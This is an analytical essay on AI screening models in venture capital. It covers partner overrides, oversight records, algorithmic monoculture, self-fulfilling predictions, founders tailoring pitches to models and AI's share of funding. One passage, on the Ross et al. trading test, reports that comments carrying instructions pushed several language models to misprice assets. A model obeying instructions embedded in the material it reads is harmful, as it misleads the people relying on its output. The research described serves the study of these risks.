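Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model puts 80% of pairs of startups in the right order and an investor 60%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 44% of pairs, and the investor is right in only about 27% of those disagreements. If she always overrules the model, accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. A veto improves accuracy only if she can recognise when she knows better, and is right in more than half of the cases where she uses it.

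The calculation changes when successes are worth much more than failures cost. Suppose a partner funds companies that the model rejected, and each either fails completely or returns 40 times the money. The partner makes a profit if more than one in 40 succeeds, even if nearly all of these overrides look like mistakes. A firm that judges its partners by how often they are right could therefore take away their power to override the model even though it makes money.

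Speed adds to the pressure. Hellmann and colleagues heard that slower firms are missing out on fast-moving deals. If a rival makes an offer within days, a partner who wants three weeks to check a model's recommendation may lose the investment. Partners then have to either trust the model or pass on the deal.

Sign-off rules and the demands of limited partners help keep people on committees, and so does the difficulty of undoing an investment. Aghion and Tirole describe how a subordinate can start a project without permission and the boss can stop it later if it's bad enough to be worth reversing. This works poorly when projects are hard to reverse, and a venture firm can't easily get its money back from a startup, so approval before payment is worth more than a review afterwards. But a firm could let a model choose small first investments and have its partners decide on the larger follow-on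 rounds.

These reasons protect people's formal authority but don't ensure that they know enough to use it. A limited partner who asks only whether humans make the final decision will therefore learn very little.

### What a firm would have to record

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of testing whether people really oversee an AI system. A checklist might ask whether the overseers have had training and have a stop button. An empirical test examines whether their oversight works in practice. A venture firm can easily pass the first kind of test with a committee that approves everything it sees. To pass the second kind, it would need records like these:

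| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Partners' judgements before they see the score | How often they would have agreed with the model anyway |
| Every override, with the reason | Whether people use their power, and on what grounds |
| What later happened to the companies in those overrides | Whether overruling the model made or lost money |
| Reviews of a random sample of rejected companies, without the scores | What the filter excludes that people would have kept |
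| Each change to the model or threshold, and who approved it | Who controls the filter itself |

Some firms already do parts of this. DealsFlow stores the reason for each override, and Hellmann and colleagues found firms that compare a model's recommendations with past committee decisions and track partners' reasons and confidence. When the model and the committee regularly disagree, these firms either improve the model or conclude that the partners know something it can't observe. But this comparison leaves out companies that never reached the committee.

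How often partners overrule a model means little by itself. If they overrule it in 2% of cases, the model may be excellent or the partners may not be paying attention. Knowing what they thought before they saw the model's scores would help to distinguish the two. If they disagreed with the model on 40% of companies before seeing its scores and on 2% afterwards, it is changing their minds in most of the cases where they disagreed. The companies' outcomes would then show whether the partners were right to change their minds.

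A review of rejected companies can be small. In the earlier example, a firm could pick 300 of the 9,700 rejected companies at random and have people assess them without seeing the scores. If the reviewers wanted to meet six of them, or 2%, the filter would be excluding about 194 companies they would want to meet, almost two thirds as many as it lets through. If they wanted to meet none, the firm could be about 95% confident that the true share was below 1%, or fewer than 97 companies. At two and a half minutes per company, the time limit in the MIT Solve experiment, one person could finish the review in about 12 and a half hours.

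## What happens when many investors rely on similar models?

A founder whom one investor wrongly rejects can try another, but this helps less if both rely on the same model or on models that make the same mistakes, a situation called algorithmic monoculture. Language models from different companies tend to make similar mistakes, so using several of them protects founders less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. But nobody appears to have measured how often the AI tools of different venture firms reject the same startups, and investors copied one another long before they had AI.

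### One model instead of ten opinions

Suppose ten investors each wrongly reject a good startup 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all ten reject it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If they all switch to a shared model that errs 20% of the time, each investor makes fewer mistakes, but the chance that all ten reject the startup rises to 20%.

Independent judgement also makes bad startups more likely to get funded. If each of the same ten investors wrongly accepts a bad startup 30% of the time, the chance that at least one backs it is about 97%. If all ten instead rely on one model that wrongly accepts 20% of bad startups, the chance is 20%. At the earliest stage, though, missing a great company usually costs more than backing a bad one.

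### When a more accurate model makes the group worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared model can be more accurate than every person it replaces and still make the group's choices worse on average.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the human evaluators make independent mistakes.

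The following venture capital example uses invented numbers. Two investors each fund one startup from a pool that contains one outstanding startup. An investor using her own judgement ranks it first 50% of the time, and the shared model does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, it ranks too low for anyone using that ranking to choose it. The table shows an investor's chance of funding the outstanding startup.

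| Her method | If the other investor uses own judgement | If the other investor uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Shared model | 52.5% | 35% |

The model is the better choice for her whatever the other investor does. But if both use it, the chance that either of them funds the outstanding startup is 70%, compared with 75% if both use their own judgement. The model doesn't help whoever chooses second, because if the model ranked the outstanding startup first, the other investor has already taken it. The chance is highest, at 85%, when only one of them uses the model, but the other would then want to switch to it.

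The group loses only when the model is slightly more accurate than people. In this example, a model that is right more than 75% of the time would beat two independent investors. A single investor would do better to ignore a model that is right less than two thirds of the time.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof needs two conditions. First, the firm that chooses second must do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate one that the first firm has already used. Second, it must do better when the first firm chooses less accurately. Several standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but in another model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The losses in their examples are small. In one example the loss is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average value per firm falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

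### Investors already copy one another

The ten-investor example exaggerates the damage because it assumes people's mistakes are unrelated. If all ten instead follow the same opinion on one startup in ten and judge the rest independently, the chance that they all reject a good startup rises to 3%, about 5,000 times the earlier figure. To do as badly as the shared model, they would have to follow the same opinion on two thirds of startups.

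It is unclear how often real investors herd, but some certainly do. *Herd Behavior in Venture Capital Market* finds herding in China and links it to good news about an industry and to greater uncertainty. Investors who respond to the same good news aren't necessarily copying one another. The link with uncertainty is more worrying, because solid information about a new technology is usually scarce. Investors may therefore follow one another most when an independent opinion would be most useful.

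People do disagree when they work alone. In the Kickstarter tournament, Csaszar and colleagues found only modest correlations between the three investors' rankings. None of them knew what the others thought, whereas a venture partner often knows who else is investing. A firm could preserve some of this independence by having partners write down their opinions before discussing a deal.

### The case for a shared model

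*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that shared models are less harmful than critics suppose. Raghavan also co-authored the original result. The paper is mostly about hiring, and its arguments don't all apply equally well to venture capital.

Critics worry that a shared model will shut some people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if ten firms each have one job to fill, ten people will get jobs however the firms rank them, so a shared model changes who misses out but not how many people do. A candidate who narrowly misses the first job moves up the list for the next.

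This is only partly true of venture capital. Funds have a certain amount to invest, so money that one startup doesn't get will usually go to another. But unlike a person, who can hold only one job, a startup can take money from many investors and raise a larger round if enough of them like it. Investors with the same ranking could therefore put more money into fewer companies. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking can exclude more people when several judges can pick the same winner, as with film awards, though they expect competition to encourage some variety. A small first funding round is more like a job, because once two or three investors have filled it, the others have to look elsewhere.

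It also matters which startups miss out. If investors share a model that underrates businesses with few precedents, they may reject every company working on a particular technology. Separate models would not help much if they all had the same bias.

**Pooling information.** Ten evaluators together usually know more than one. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, and firms with separate estimates of each candidate chose better than firms that shared a single, equally accurate estimate. But firms that shared the average of the separate estimates did best. A shared model can therefore be an improvement if it combines what everyone knows. A shared model in venture capital probably won't do this, because firms compete on private information, such as what a startup's customers told them, and have little reason to give it to a model that their rivals use.

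Hedden and Raghavan also argue that competition limits the damage, since a firm can profit by hiring good candidates whom others overlook. They cite a proof that when firms choose their methods freely, the total value of their choices is at least half of the best possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reaches a similarly reassuring conclusion about the hiring model. But a loss of half the value would still be large, even if the known examples are much milder. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that such ratios break down when some choices have negative value, and most startups lose money for their investors. The reward for backing an overlooked startup is large, but it may take a decade to arrive.

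**Exploration.** Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection. In their model, people take turns choosing between two options of unknown quality, and each picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who sees that record avoids it, and nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Separate groups with separate records are less likely to all have the same bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely to leave people wrong about which option is better.

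This objection applies more directly to new technology than to hiring. Firms that can't get their favourite candidates have to try other people, but every investor can abandon a technology after a few early failures. Some investors may still keep trying, and Hedden and Raghavan note that a small share of people who like risk, or who don't always follow the recommendations, can do enough exploring for everyone. One persistent venture firm may be able to fund an inexpensive software idea on its own, but probably not a new kind of reactor.

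### Do different models make different mistakes?

No published study appears to have compared the choices that AI tools make at different venture firms. A direct test would give the same new startups to several firms' tools and count how many good ones they all rejected.

The closest evidence comes from the Kickstarter tournament. Most versions of GPT-5 ranked the 30 projects similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The human investors agreed less with the best models, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58.

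Models from different companies may share mistakes too. Combining the rankings of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini raised the correlation with the real results from 0.74 (Gemini alone) to 0.77. If their mistakes had been unrelated, a simple average should have reached about 0.83. This is weak evidence because it comes from only 30 projects.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analyzes 2,485 pairs of models on tests with known answers. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points, and the rate was higher for more accurate models.

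Such figures need a baseline, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models seem to agree too much depends on this baseline and on which models and questions researchers choose.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested decisions closer to investing. They had seven language models trade in 64 invented situations that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, recent price movements and analysts' opinions. For each model, they removed the part of its behaviour that the price gap explained, then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

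The more capable two models were, the more alike they behaved. Whether they came from the same company made no significant difference.

The sample is small. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent observations. Only about three pairs can have come from the same company, which is too few to rule out an effect.

Similar behaviour was useful when the models had good information. In a simulated market, prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then gave every model comments that all described the stated value as 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, prices were five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders. The comments also included instructions to use the lower estimate, so the models may partly have been following those instructions.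 In venture capital, a misleading industry report could have a similar effect if every firm's screening tool found it in a web search.

Some evidence from real markets suggests that similarity matters more than automation itself. In *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy*, Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas (2026) studied the flow of money into and out of shares in 19 emerging markets. Herding by algorithmic funds worsened outflows after American interest-rate shocks, but only in turbulent periods. The result is fragile, since it weakens when the 2008–09 crisis is excluded.

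### Would several providers help?

Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies doesn't address the main cause of shared mistakes. When N models have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average behaviour is

σ²(1 − ρ)/N + ρσ²,

where σ² is the variance of a single model. The first part shrinks as a firm adds models, but the second doesn't. In the trading test, the variance was 0.021 for one model and could never fall below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

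A second model can still be worth having. Suppose two models each wrongly reject 20% of good startups. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would reject the same good startup 4% of the time. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.48, this would rise to about 12%, which is still much better than the 20% rejected by one model alone. To miss fewer good startups, the firm has to look at every startup that either model passes, which means more reading.

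Taking a majority vote can lose the benefit of using several models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. In venture capital, the outvoted model might be the only one to identify the promise of an unusual startup.

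A firm could instead ask a person to decide whenever its models disagree, but this wouldn't catch mistakes that all the models make. In a small test of four models on 46 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six questions that all four got wrong. When models from two companies chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports on a simulated freight market in which 50 companies used language models to choose among 20 carriers. When the set of carriers stayed the same, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same carrier on the first day. Dividing the companies among the three providers had no clear effect on the concentration of their choices, though the test was too small to rule out a modest one. Giving the models each carrier's remaining capacity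 reduced concentration by about a third. Funding rounds often have limited room too, so giving investors' tools data on which rounds are nearly full might spread money more widely than changing providers would.

Some evidence suggests that models judge differently. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) tested models on assessing the risk posed by merchants and found that their scoring biases differed by more than a full point. Two firms using different models with the same pass mark could therefore reject different startups, although the models may still rank the startups in the same order. Tang and Carson note that even a single model can give different answers on repeated runs.

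Investors could also ask a model to look for startups that others would miss. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) offers some evidence that this could work. In its experiments, people made matching choices 14% of the time and different models did so far more often, but nearly all pairs of models matched less when they had a reason to differ.

Investors' choices would probably vary more if they used different information than if they used different models. Many venture firms buy the same databases and search the same web pages, so tools from different providers may miss the same facts. A firm that has an engineer test a startup's product gets evidence that its rivals' models don't have.

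### Why a return to human judgement could be harder

If relying on shared models turned out badly, investors could try to go back to judging startups themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) offers a theory of why going back might be harder than adopting the models was. The theory is about stock markets, and the paper's data don't test whether investors lose skill.

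In the theory, fund managers adopt AI partly because it is risky to stand out. A manager who departs from the consensus and does badly may lose her job. Once this pressure passes a tipping point, the market jumps to a state in which most managers rely on AI. They then get less practice, and their own judgement becomes less accurate. In each period, the variance of a manager's errors grows by a factor of

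1 + κd,

where d is the weight she gives to AI, from 0 to 1, and κ is the rate at which unused skill fades. If κ were 5% a year and she relied on AI completely, the variance would be 63% higher after ten years.

Suppose managers trust their own judgement as long as the career penalty for standing out is below 10, on an invented scale. If the penalty rises to 11, they switch to AI. If they kept their skills, they would switch back as soon as the penalty fell below 10. But if lack of practice has reduced the value of their judgement by 4, they will switch back only when the penalty falls below 6. Meng and Chen prove that, in models like theirs, this gap between the two thresholds can't arise unless something makes the alternative to AI worse over time. Their theory also assumes that AI predictions are partly self-fulfilling, which makes the AI look more accurate than it is.

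Meng and Chen found that the portfolios of large American investment managers have become more alike. The average overlap between their ten largest holdings rose from 38% before late 2016 to 52% afterwards. AI is only one possible reason. Another is the rise of a few very large technology companies.

Venture investors could be especially slow to regain lost skills because they wait years for results and because, as Hellmann and colleagues found, many firms are cutting the junior jobs where people learn the work. However, Lyonnet and Stern's results suggest that many investors weren't very good at picking companies in the first place, so they may have less skill to lose.

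Even a mediocre judge is useful if her mistakes differ from the model's. In the earlier example, two investors had an 85% chance of funding the outstanding startup when one used the model and the other used her own judgement. If lack of practice reduced her accuracy from 50% to 20%, their chance would fall to 76%, not much better than the 70% they would have if both used the model.

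## Can a funding model make its own predictions come true?

A funding model can help make its own predictions come true, because the companies it rates highly get money that helps them survive. It also affects what later models can learn, since unfunded companies produce few results and founders change their pitches once they know what scores well. The theory of these feedback loops is well developed, but in venture funding researchers have measured only parts of them. Nobody appears to have followed a whole loop from a model's score, through the funding, to the next version of the model.

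### Stable is not the same as best

A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce predictions that influence their own outcomes, which it calls performative. In its framework, the data depend on which model is in use, whereas standard machine learning treats the data as coming from a fixed source.

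| Symbol | General meaning | Meaning for a funding model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's parameters | How much each fact about a startup counts towards its score |
| Z = (X, Y) | Known facts X and outcome Y | A startup's team, industry and so on, and whether it later raised another round |
| D(θ) | The distribution of data when model θ is in use | The startups and outcomes that would exist if investors followed these scores |
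| ℓ(Z; θ) | The loss, or size of the error | How far the score was from what happened to one startup |

The average error of a model on the data it helps to create is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They collect the data D(θₜ) that the current model θₜ produced, then choose the next model θₜ₊₁ that has the smallest average error on that data. If retraining keeps returning the same model, that model is performatively stable. It may differ from the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest performative risk.

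Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, an example that is easy to adapt to funding. Suppose that, without any model, 60% of founders who once worked at a large technology company raise another round, and 40% of other founders do. Each rate differs from an even chance by μ = 0.1. Investors then act on the model's scores, and each percentage point between a score and 50% moves the actual rate a further ε = 0.2 points in the same direction.

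The first model predicts 60% and 40%. Because investors follow it, the outcomes are 62% and 38%. The retrained model predicts those figures, which moves the outcomes to 62.4% and 37.6%. Repeated retraining settles at 62.5% and 37.5%, where θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.125. The predictions then match the outcomes exactly, but a fifth of the gap between the two groups exists because investors follow the model.

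The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.167. It predicts 66.7% and 33.3%, but the outcomes are 63.3% and 36.7%, so its predictions are too extreme. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, because it pushes outcomes further from 50%, which makes them easier to forecast. "Optimal" here refers only to forecasting error, and a model could reach this point by making founders' fortunes more unequal without finding any better companies.

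Retraining doesn't always settle, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes only a limited change in the data. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. Without those conditions, the stable model can be worse than the optimal one by any amount, as an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows.

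### Three loops

Feedback can reach a funding model in three ways. They roughly match the outcome, model and adversarial feedback loops in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative prediction.

| Loop | How it works | Evidence from venture funding |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Funding helps a company survive and raise more, so the model's choice looks correct | Some firms feed portfolio results back into their models; the effect on later scores is inferred |
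| Missing outcomes | Nobody sees how a rejected company would have done with the money | The gap in the data is certain; its effect on later funding is inferred |
| Adaptation | Founders change their pitches or companies to suit the model | Investors report it; nobody has measured how common it is or how much it changes funding |

Bonelli found that venture firms moved towards familiar businesses after adopting models. This is consistent with the first two loops, but it doesn't show whether retraining made the shift grow.

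### When money produces the success

A model with no skill can build an impressive record. Suppose a firm chooses among 1,000 equally good startups, 100 of them in Boston, using a model that favours Boston for no good reason. Each startup has a 20% chance of raising another round without the firm's money and a 40% chance with it. The firm funds all 100 Boston startups, and 40 of them raise another round, compared with 180 of the other 900. The model's choices have succeeded twice as often as its rejections, so a model trained on these results will also favour Boston.

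The problem is worst when success is defined as further funding. Other investors may treat the first investment as a good sign, and some of the scoring systems that Hellmann and colleagues describe award points for earlier backing by well-regarded investors. One firm's decision then raises the company's score at the next firm, whose investment makes the first firm's prediction correct. This can happen before the company has sold anything. Profit is a safer measure because investors can't create it just by agreeing with one another, though their money can still help create it by paying for engineers and sales staff.

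Jackson and Strebulaev come closest to measuring self-fulfilling predictions in venture capital. They find that investors who unexpectedly made the Midas List went on to back more successful companies. For stock markets, Meng and Chen estimate the strength of the feedback from predictions to prices at 0.28, on a scale from 0 to just under 1. They infer this from how slowly gaps between prices and underlying values close. Such gaps can persist for other reasons, and Meng and Chen say their estimate doesn't establish causation.

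A venture firm could estimate the effect of its own money by comparing companies that scored just above the pass mark with those just below it. Their scores are nearly the same, so if the funded companies do much better, the money is a more likely explanation than a difference in quality. Few firms make enough investments to do this well, but a group of firms could pool their results.

### Can retraining correct the mistake?

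There is a strong argument that these fears are exaggerated. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that repeated retraining can recover the true ranking of candidates even when the model has far more influence on outcomes than quality does. His main example is a video site that gives prominence to videos it expects people to watch for a long time. The expected outcome is

αf* + βf,

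where f* is the item's true quality, f is the model's prediction, and α and β are the strengths of the two influences. The prediction feeds on itself, but quality enters afresh in every round, and its influence accumulates.

Correcting a model's errors through retraining can be slow. Suppose a startup's outcome depends on its quality, with a weight of 0.1, and on the model's prediction, with a weight of 0.9. One startup has a true quality of 1 and another 0.5, but the first model scores them 0 and 1. Each retraining shrinks the errors by a tenth, so the better startup doesn't move ahead until the 11th. That would take 11 days for a video site that retrains daily, but 88 years for a venture firm that waits eight years for each set of results.

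If β is greater than 1, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt shows that developers can prevent this by adding a penalty for large predictions, or by rescaling the predictions after each round. Either method recovers the ranking of companies but not the true size of the differences between them. The ranking is enough for an investor who only wants to know which companies are best.

But the ranking can still go wrong if money helps some companies more than others. Without a penalty, each prediction settles at s/(1 − β), where s is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. A startup with s = 10 and β = 0.3 scores 14.3, while one with s = 9 and β = 0.6 scores 22.5. The ranking no longer reflects quality alone, though an investor may be happy with that, since funding the companies that money helps most can be profitable.

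Hardt's proofs also assume that every kind of candidate continues to appear in the data. A video with a low prediction still gets a few viewers, but a field of technology that no investor funds may produce no companies. Retraining would then have no data from that field with which to correct the model.

### Two equal fields, one of them abandoned

In an invented example, two fields of technology have the same true success rate of 10%. In the early data, 12 of 100 companies succeeded in the first field and 1 of 20 in the second. The recorded rates are 12% and 5%, so a model that always funds the field with the higher rate will fund the first.

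As the firm makes more investments, the first field's recorded rate drifts down towards 10%. The second field's rate stays at 5% because nobody adds to its record. The model would switch to the second field only if the first field's recorded rate fell below 5%, and the chance that this ever happens is less than one in 100,000. An early result as poor as the second field's is also fairly common, since a field with a 10% success rate will produce at most one success in 20 attempts about 39% of the time.

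The firm loses nothing here because the two fields are equally good, but society may lose a technology. The firm also loses if the second field is better. That is quite possible, since even a field with a 15% success rate would produce a record this poor about 18% of the time.

Now suppose the firm makes 100 equal investments a year and reserves a tenth of them for the second field, which has the worse record. After ten years, the second field would on average have 11 successes in 120 attempts, or 9.2%, and the first would have 102 in 1,000, or 10.2%. The gap would shrink from seven percentage points to one. The table shows what the firm gives up to gain this knowledge, depending on the second field's true success rate.

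| True rate in the second field | Successes a year without exploration | Successes a year with exploration, once the records are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 15% | 10 | 14.5 |

At worst, the firm gives up half a success a year, or 5% of its total. If the second field is better, the firm eventually moves 90% of its money there and its total rises by 45%. If results were immediate, the better field's record would, on average, overtake the other field's in the third year.

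In practice, exploration would be more expensive and less informative. A firm may be able to afford ten exploratory investments a year in software, but not ten new reactors. Exploration can also miss the rare successes that a venture fund depends on. If one company in 100 becomes a huge success, 100 exploratory investments have a 37% chance of including none. The firm would then have good evidence about the field's ordinary failure rate but almost none about its huge successes.

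Firms can get some of the missing data at no cost when rivals fund the companies they reject. This works less well if the rivals use similar models. Government records, such as the French tax files that Lyonnet and Stern used, can show what happened to companies nobody backed, but not what they would have achieved with venture money.

### A screening model that explores

Hiring has the same problem, because a firm never learns how well the applicants it didn't interview would have done. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built a screening model designed to favor applicants it has little data on. They suggest the approach could also suit investing and research funding.

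The researchers used 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their CVs. The researchers trained two models on people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then had each model choose from people who applied over the next 16 months. After every 100 applicants, they retrained both models with the new results.

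The ordinary model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring model used

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × B,

where B is an exploration bonus. The bonus is large when an applicant's education, work history or other characteristics differ from those in the training data, so the model ranks people by an optimistic estimate of their chances. As the data on a type of applicant build up, the bonus shrinks.

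The same idea would eventually bring money back to the abandoned field, without anyone having to reserve a tenth of the money beforehand. If the bonus is an ordinary margin of error, the first field starts with an optimistic estimate of about 18% and the second with 15%. The model begins by funding the first field, but further investments there narrow the margin of error and so lower the optimistic estimate. After about 160 of them, the second field has the higher score and the model funds it.

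Li and colleagues compared both models with the company's recruiters.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share eventually hired | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring model's hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the ordinary model's, but it still did far better than the recruiters. It also chose many more people from groups that were rare in the data, without being told to. Using simulated data, Li and colleagues found that exploring models were also better at learning how applicants' quality changed over time. That would be useful in venture capital, where a technology that failed ten years ago may have become practical since.

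The test was retrospective, so the hiring rates for the models are estimates. Most of the applicants the models chose were never interviewed, so the researchers inferred their results from similar applicants who were. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that weren't in the data. That seems unlikely, because recruiters saw little more than the researchers did, and applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better than those who got past lenient ones. The models could learn only from people the company had interviewed. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates but recruiters had interviewed only five, it received results for just those five.

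A venture firm can't copy this directly, because an interview takes a few hours and an investment may cost millions of dollars. It could still apply the bonus to screening, by having partners meet some companies because the model is unsure about them. A meeting can show whether the partners would have rejected a company, though not whether the company will succeed.

A cheaper improvement is to stop counting rejections as failures. Some hiring systems record every applicant who wasn't interviewed as unsuitable. Li and colleagues avoided this because it confuses the recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality. A similar problem arises in a venture model if its training data label startups as failures because nobody funded them.

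### Founders write for the machine

Some of the investors Hellmann and colleagues interviewed said founders adjust their websites and profiles to match the keywords and categories they think AI screening rewards. The investors compared this to companies writing web pages so that chatbots will mention them. Some considered the practice resourceful and relied on later meetings to separate substance from presentation, while others added checks.

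A useful signal can lose nearly all its value when founders adapt to the model. Suppose 10% of startups are good, and 40% of the good ones but only 10% of the others say on their website that they have a pilot customer. A startup that makes this claim has a 31% chance of being good. Once founders learn that the claim raises their score, 90% of good startups and 80% of the others make it, and the chance falls to 11%, barely above the 10% from picking at random. Retraining the model would reduce the weight it gives the claim, and founders would then look for another claim that raises their score.

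Founders can improve their companies by adapting to what investors reward, for example by finding a pilot customer. But a founder may also drop an unusual product for one that fits the software's categories. The model would then influence what people propose before it filters any proposals, and records of rejected companies would not show the idea the founder gave up. It is unknown how often this happens.

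Founders can also have a language model write the pitch, which may help for a reason unrelated to the company. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, took human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had language models write a second description of each. Five models then chose between the two versions, seeing each pair in both orders. A small group of people made the same kind of choice without knowing which descriptions were AI-written. The table shows how often the models and the people chose the item with the AI-written description.

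| Item | Writer | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

For products, people clearly liked the AI versions less than the models did, which suggests that the models weren't simply choosing better writing. Laurito and colleagues warn that people may have to pay for AI writing help just to avoid a disadvantage, which they call a "gate tax".

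The human comparison is weak because it used only 13 research assistants in total, with six for each type of item. The models are old, and some often chose whichever text came first. None of the texts was a startup pitch, and a venture firm's system usually checks more than the prose. The result for products is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't show how much an AI-written deck would raise a founder's score.

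The models seem to prefer AI-written text in general, not just their own. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices and found that a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general preferences would predict, a difference that could easily be chance. One AI-written pitch may therefore appeal to all the models, so a founder doesn't need to know which one a venture firm uses.

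Yu (2025) points out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the models may not be recognising AI authorship. Żatuchin cites research in which models gave higher ratings to text that was more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. If this explains their apparent preference for AI-written text, a founder with an unfamiliar technology could be at a disadvantage even with an AI-written pitch, because an accurate description of the technology may contain less predictable language.

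Human investors are reacting the other way. *AI Pitch Decks* (Stanislavova, 2026) describes venture capitalists as facing a "sea of sameness" now that so many founders use AI. *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop* (Robbins, 2026), published by PitchBook, calls founders' use of AI in emails and decks investors' latest screening test. Paul Graham, co-founder of Y Combinator, says in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that he has never knowingly finished reading an email signed by a person but written by an AI.

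A founder may therefore have to satisfy both software that scores AI-written pitches higher and a partner who prefers the founder's own words. Since the software usually screens pitches first, one in the founder's own words could be rejected before the partner sees it. Firms can test for this by running the same startups through their screening system twice, once with the original text and once with an AI rewrite that adds no facts, and counting how many cross the pass mark.

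## Is AI directing money towards AI?

Nobody appears to have tested whether investors who use AI tools put more money into AI than they otherwise would. AI companies receive most American venture capital, and language models readily recommend AI when people ask for advice. But the boom in AI investment began before investors made much use of language models, and a few very large deals account for much of its recent growth.

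### What the boom consists of

In the first nine months of 2026, AI companies received 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in American startups, the highest share in NVCA's records. The table compares investment in AI startups with investment in all others, using NVCA's yearly totals and the nine-month figures for 2026.

| Year | AI companies ($ billion) | All other companies ($ billion) | AI's share |
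|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 12 | 71 | 15% |
| 2019 | 38 | 118 | 25% |
| 2021 | 121 | 237 | 34% |
| 2022 | 84 | 153 | 36% |
| 2023 | 71 | 96 | 42% |
| 2024 | 116 | 99 | 54% |
| 2025 | 209 | 110 | 65% |
| 2026, nine months | 427 | 89 | 83% |

Funding for startups outside AI fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023, when AI funding fell too. Since then, these startups have received between $96 billion and $110 billion a year, and 2026 is on pace for about $119 billion. AI's share has doubled since 2023 because AI companies attracted new money, not because funding for other startups fell. Some of that new money might otherwise have gone to other startups, but the totals can't show how much.

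Very large deals explain much of the increase. The five largest deals of the first quarter went to OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks. OpenAI's round alone was $122 billion, according to KPMG (2026), or almost a quarter of the nine-month total for the whole country. Those five deals and the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in the second quarter make up about half of that total. Without these six deals, AI's share would be about 65%.

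AI companies' share of deals is much smaller than their share of the money, and it has stopped rising. Their share of deals grew from about 15% in 2016 to 43% in 2025, and was still 43% in the first half of 2026, when they received 86% of the money. AI companies raised more in 2026 because their rounds were larger.

AI's share of venture money has also fallen a little since the summer. NVCA's totals imply that AI took roughly 70% of American venture money in the third quarter. Worldwide, it took 64%, or $102 billion of $159 billion, according to Crunchbase data in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). The worldwide share was lower than in the two previous quarters but 14 percentage points higher than a year earlier.

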